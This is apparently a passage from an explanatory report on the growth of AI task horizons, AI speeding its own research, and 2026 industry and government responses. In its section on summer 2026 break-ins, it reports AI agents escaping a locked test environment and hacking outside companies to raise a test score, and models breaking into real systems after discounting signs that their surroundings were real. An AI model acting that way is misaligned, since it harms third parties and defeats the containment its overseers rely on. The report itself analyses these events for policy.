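The two levels differ twelvefold, but at the current pace models would pass them only 13 months apart, so a rough estimate of the danger level would be quite useful. These dates are for tidy, checkable tasks at 50% success. They would probably be later for messy work or work that has to be reliable.

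Although the doubling time is much longer than COVID-19's, it is short compared with the time that institutions need. A response that takes a year spans 3.3 doublings at the current pace. In March 2020, restrictions needed nine days to show up in Britain's case counts, which was three. To keep horizons below 2,000 hours, a response with a one-year lag would have to begin at

2,000 · 2^(−12/3.6) ≈ 200 hours

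a point that models would reach in about ten months if the trend continued.

Detection also lags, though the delay is fairly short. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model. It completed its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, almost seven weeks later, or about 0.4 of a doubling time. Developers know sooner, because they use stronger models internally before releasing them. They are a few steps ahead of the public on the same curve, roughly as Italy was ahead of Britain in early 2020. However, the British public could see Italy's hospitals on television, whereas most of what happens inside AI companies is confidential.

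### Profit, and harm that may come suddenly

Like chipmakers, AI developers earn more when the trend continues and lose customers if they fall behind, so nobody has to persuade them to keep it going. But the history of chips suggests that these incentives may not be enough. Companies had equally strong reasons to raise clock speeds, which stopped rising when one of the causes of their growth ran out. For AI, the causes of growth include computing power for training, better algorithms and tasks with checkable answers. To do for AI what Moore did for chips in 1975, a forecaster would have to estimate how long each of these can keep growing, which can't be read from the time-horizon chart.

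The commercial incentive also affects the measurement. An AI developer could gain from a model that does very well on the kind of task evaluators use, even if it improves less at ordinary work. This can happen without cheating, because developers train most on problems they can score, and those are also the easiest to put in a test. A chipmaker, by contrast, gains little by overstating a chip's transistor count, because customers soon find out what the chip can do.

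Harm need not rise smoothly with ability. Chlorine in the stratosphere tripled with little visible effect before the Antarctic ozone hole appeared. Something similar could happen with AI for a simple reason. Suppose a harmful project has ten stages and fails if any one of them fails. If a model has a 50% chance at each stage, the whole project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10). At 90% per stage, it succeeds about a third of the time:

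0.9^10 ≈ 35%

Slightly less than a doubling in ability would have turned a negligible risk into a serious one. In real projects, a model can retry a failed step or get help from a person, and a defender may block it at any point, so the change could be more gradual or come earlier. Still, the calculation shows why a long period without serious harm would be weak evidence that the next few doublings are safe.

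The harm that people fear could just as easily come long after models reach very long horizons on software tasks. This could happen if models improve slowly at judgment and messy work.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI models can do the work of the people who improve them, which was not true in any earlier case. They now write software, run experiments and analyse results at the companies that build them. If this makes research faster, the doubling time for task horizons should shrink. Earlier growth could also speed itself up, as when engineers used computers to design better computers or when COVID-19 variants spread faster than the original virus.

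The best evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide uncertainty range for this estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, which implies that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues, whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* described AI speeding up its own development, now expect AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027.

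Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It also said that much of this material was open to several interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it.

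The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lewis's objection matters a lot here because "twice as fast" means the score rises twice as many points in a year, which is meaningful only if the points are equal steps. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The steeper line appears when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

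Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what such a speed-up would require of researchers. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. They in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up,

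speed of algorithmic progress = √(speed of labour)

and researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Since the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra raised her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at around 12 times.

The agreement between these two numbers is less reassuring than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the square root and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Controlled experiments are more trustworthy but still small. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two AI models on a single task with a clear score, so it doesn't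 show how much either would speed up a whole laboratory.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

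Anthropic may be further ahead, or the two companies may be measuring different things. Google's October report is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's pace is typical of the industry. It is weaker evidence that the speed-up will stay confined to one company, since a speed-up that depends on model quality should reach the others as their models catch up.

Even modest feedback would change the forecast. Going from a task horizon of 27 hours to one of 2,000 takes about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at a constant pace. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about 17 months. If each takes 10% longer, because ideas get harder to find or computing power runs short, it takes about 29 months. The doublings so far are too few and too noisy to show which of these paths AI is on.

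## How have AI developers and governments responded to the trend so far?

Developers and officials often cite the speed of AI progress, but most of the concrete steps they took in 2026 followed an incident or a demonstration of a model's abilities. The clearest exception came in November, when Anthropic declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Three proposals before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law and none appears to use a time horizon as a trigger.

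### What prompted each step

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason given, or what came just before |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits access to its Mythos model | The model's hacking ability |
| July | OpenAI pauses model training | Its AI agents broke into other companies' systems |
| July | AI company employees ask for tools to slow development | Expected automation of AI research |
| September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown | Faster progress and the OpenAI break-ins |
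| November | Anthropic says it has met its threshold | Expected acceleration |
| November | Three House members outline the SAFE AI Act | The break-ins and expert warnings |

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump administration officials after the April announcement of Mythos. They had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. Time horizons had been growing exponentially for years by then, so one striking demonstration seems to have influenced officials more than the trend had.

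Lawsuits have mostly addressed problems other than the growth in AI task horizons. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, Tech Policy Press reported, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Such a claim can succeed regardless of how fast AI is improving.

### Where the trend appears in official documents

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, used task lengths to describe progress. It reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also extended the trend to illustrate what AI might do by 2030. But it made no policy recommendations, so it didn't link any point on the trend to a specific action.

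Laws and bills mostly use inputs or company size instead to decide which models or developers to cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Great American AI Act, a draft that circulated in Congress in June, would have covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to ArcaMax. The first version of the FRONTIER Act followed in July and used computing power, revenue and spending, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, said tying the rules to research spending would spare smaller companies.

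A regulator can easily check these thresholds by reading a company's accounts, whereas estimating a time horizon would take months of tests. But the thresholds are poor measures of danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so models that stay under a fixed limit on calculations become more capable over time.

One bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, addresses the trend directly. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI, track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the bill as a direct response to the employees' letter in July. Monitoring would detect advances sooner, but someone would still have to decide what to do with the results.

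### Anthropic's threshold

In 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back new models whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its policy still has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had met that threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

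Declaring the threshold early is sensible because the quantity may double several times before a response takes effect. But meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training, because the company is no longer committed to pausing unilaterally. Its managers still decide whether to slow down, and investors and the public can judge that decision mainly from what Anthropic and its evaluators disclose.

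Outside evaluators now have more access to AI companies than they used to. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

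Evaluators inside a company can notice faster progress or a worrying incident before the public sees the model involved. This shortens the detection lag, but it shortens the response lag only if someone with the power to act is ready to use their findings. Redactions also limit what outsiders learn, as they did with METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the companies as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

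Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

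The OpenAI break-ins hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers them serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a group of agents with the same tendencies and greater ability could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

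Amodei takes the incident as evidence of how agents might behave, and uses the pace of progress to judge how soon that behaviour will become dangerous. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about threefold in 6 months and tenfold in 12. Nobody has shown that a horizon three or ten times as long would be enough for an attack on that scale, so his dates are a judgment rather than a calculation from the trend.

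### Calls to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", the employee letter of 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, in case that becomes necessary. It did not ask companies to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories, and the total later passed 1,300. OpenAI backed the letter in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control the pace.

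Amodei went further on 12 September and called for slower progress now. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns days earlier. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he also cited the OpenAI incident. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

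In 2023 he considered a slowdown pointless, because models could not yet act, deceive or hack well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to study current models. A return to the older doubling time of seven months would gain about that much time, since models would reach year-long tasks roughly 21 months later than at the current pace.

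Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation on 30 November:

- Companies would have to assess their models' risks and let outsiders test and audit them.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company.
- Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.
- The government could block risky training.

One of these limits would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If a company introduced such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months at most, which would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 5.4. The real effect would be smaller because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. The proposal would slow the trend without stopping it. Amodei regards a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly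 because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### What the critics say

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Smaller rivals may be unable to afford the audits and resident evaluators that a company of Anthropic's size can. Rules that slow everybody down could also protect the companies already ahead. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

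Anthropic's own draft bill gave critics more reason for suspicion. Politico published it on 16 October, and The Next Web reported that it would have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called imprecise.

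Sacks's accusation is a good reason to check whom each rule would burden, but it doesn't show whether the rules are needed. The proposals now in Congress go further than Anthropic's draft, and their spending thresholds would exempt most small companies if they follow the July version of FRONTIER. Having to wait before using a stronger model would also most burden the company that has one.

Other critics think Anthropic is too reckless to be trusted with the problem. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments it dropped in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl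 and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can push its competitors towards safer practices, for example when job candidates tell those competitors why they chose Anthropic. OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic, which fits his account, although a White House agreement in September had already called for similar steps across the industry. The critics' case is strongest on the pause commitment, which Anthropic gave up shortly before the acceleration that Amodei now considers dangerous.

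The technical objections to time horizons would also complicate regulation. If no scale measures AI ability in equal steps, as Lewis argues, then a legal limit on how fast ability may grow has no obvious unit. A model's time horizon might double on programming tasks but barely change on ordinary office work, so a company could choose whichever test kept it within the limit. Developers now want their models to score well, but such a limit would give some of them a reason to hide what their models can do. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by limiting inputs such as computing power, but these measure the danger less directly.

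### The three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would check models | What would trigger the main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | A finding that a model is dangerous; the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
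| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | A planned release, which would need approval in advance |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or an unacceptable danger; use inside the company counts as well as release |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of progress. Under the draft, CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. The draft does not tie this power to a particular doubling time or task length. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

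Its emergency power would come into force almost immediately. According to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the government could use it when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger". Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which is five doublings at the current pace. From November's figure of 27 hours, time horizons would by then reach

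27 · 2^(18/3.6) ≈ 860 hours

or about five working months. Even with a seven-month doubling time they would reach about 160 hours. The delay gives a new regulator time to hire staff and write standards, but the models it would oversee could be very different from those its authors had in mind.

It is uncertain whether Congress will pass the AI bills it is considering. As of mid-September, none of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to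 ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

The November elections may matter more than any of these drafts. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January and could pass a bill, but may face opposition from a White House that has dismissed calls for regulation. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

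### The White House and other governments

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements. In June it issued an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new models. On 29 September the president and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

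That summary may be slightly out of date, because a White House group called the SI Force has since told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials were considering making the accord binding. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would largely put the administration's current practice into law.

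States are acting separately. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Most earlier proposals deal with finished models, but the moratorium targets self-improvement, which could shorten the doubling time of AI task horizons.

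Outside the United States, governments have shown less interest in controlling the pace. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how international meetings moved from safety towards investment, adoption and national control of the technology. It also reports growing agreement that developers should publish safety frameworks. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but would do little to limit how fast either country's companies advance.

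### Forecasts, prepared measures and visible incidents

Some of these steps resemble the early action against CFCs, which governments restricted before anyone had proved the harm. Anthropic's threshold includes expected acceleration, and the SAFE AI Act would allow limits on growth before a dangerous model exists. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, by contrast, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web. With horizons doubling every few months, a regulator that has to wait for such proof may get it too late.

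Governments are also better prepared to act on AI than Britain was to lock down in February 2020, although so far the preparation is mostly on paper. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The employees who signed the letter asked for the same kind of preparation internationally. When COVID-19 arrived, by contrast, South Korea had already passed the law that let it approve tests within days. An American official facing a dangerous model today would still depend heavily on companies' cooperation.

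The OpenAI break-ins affected the debate. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a Republican cosponsor cited the escape in a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that another cosponsor then wanted to add rules on containing AI systems. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, told senators that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts required "a strong response".

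But the process began before the incidents. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that was already seven weeks old, and officials' attitudes had begun to change with Mythos in April. Schiff (2026) cites both rogue agents and unexpectedly fast progress in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, so even the sponsors' reasons don't show how much each mattered. The ozone hole probably played a similar part in the 1980s, when countries were already discussing a treaty.

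The ozone hole and the AI break-ins revealed different kinds of problem. The gases that the treaty restricted turned out to be causing the ozone hole, so cutting them dealt with the cause. The AI break-ins happened during tests, some of which the testers had set up badly. Companies could prevent many repeats by isolating their tests properly, but this would remove the most visible reason for concern without slowing the models' improvement.
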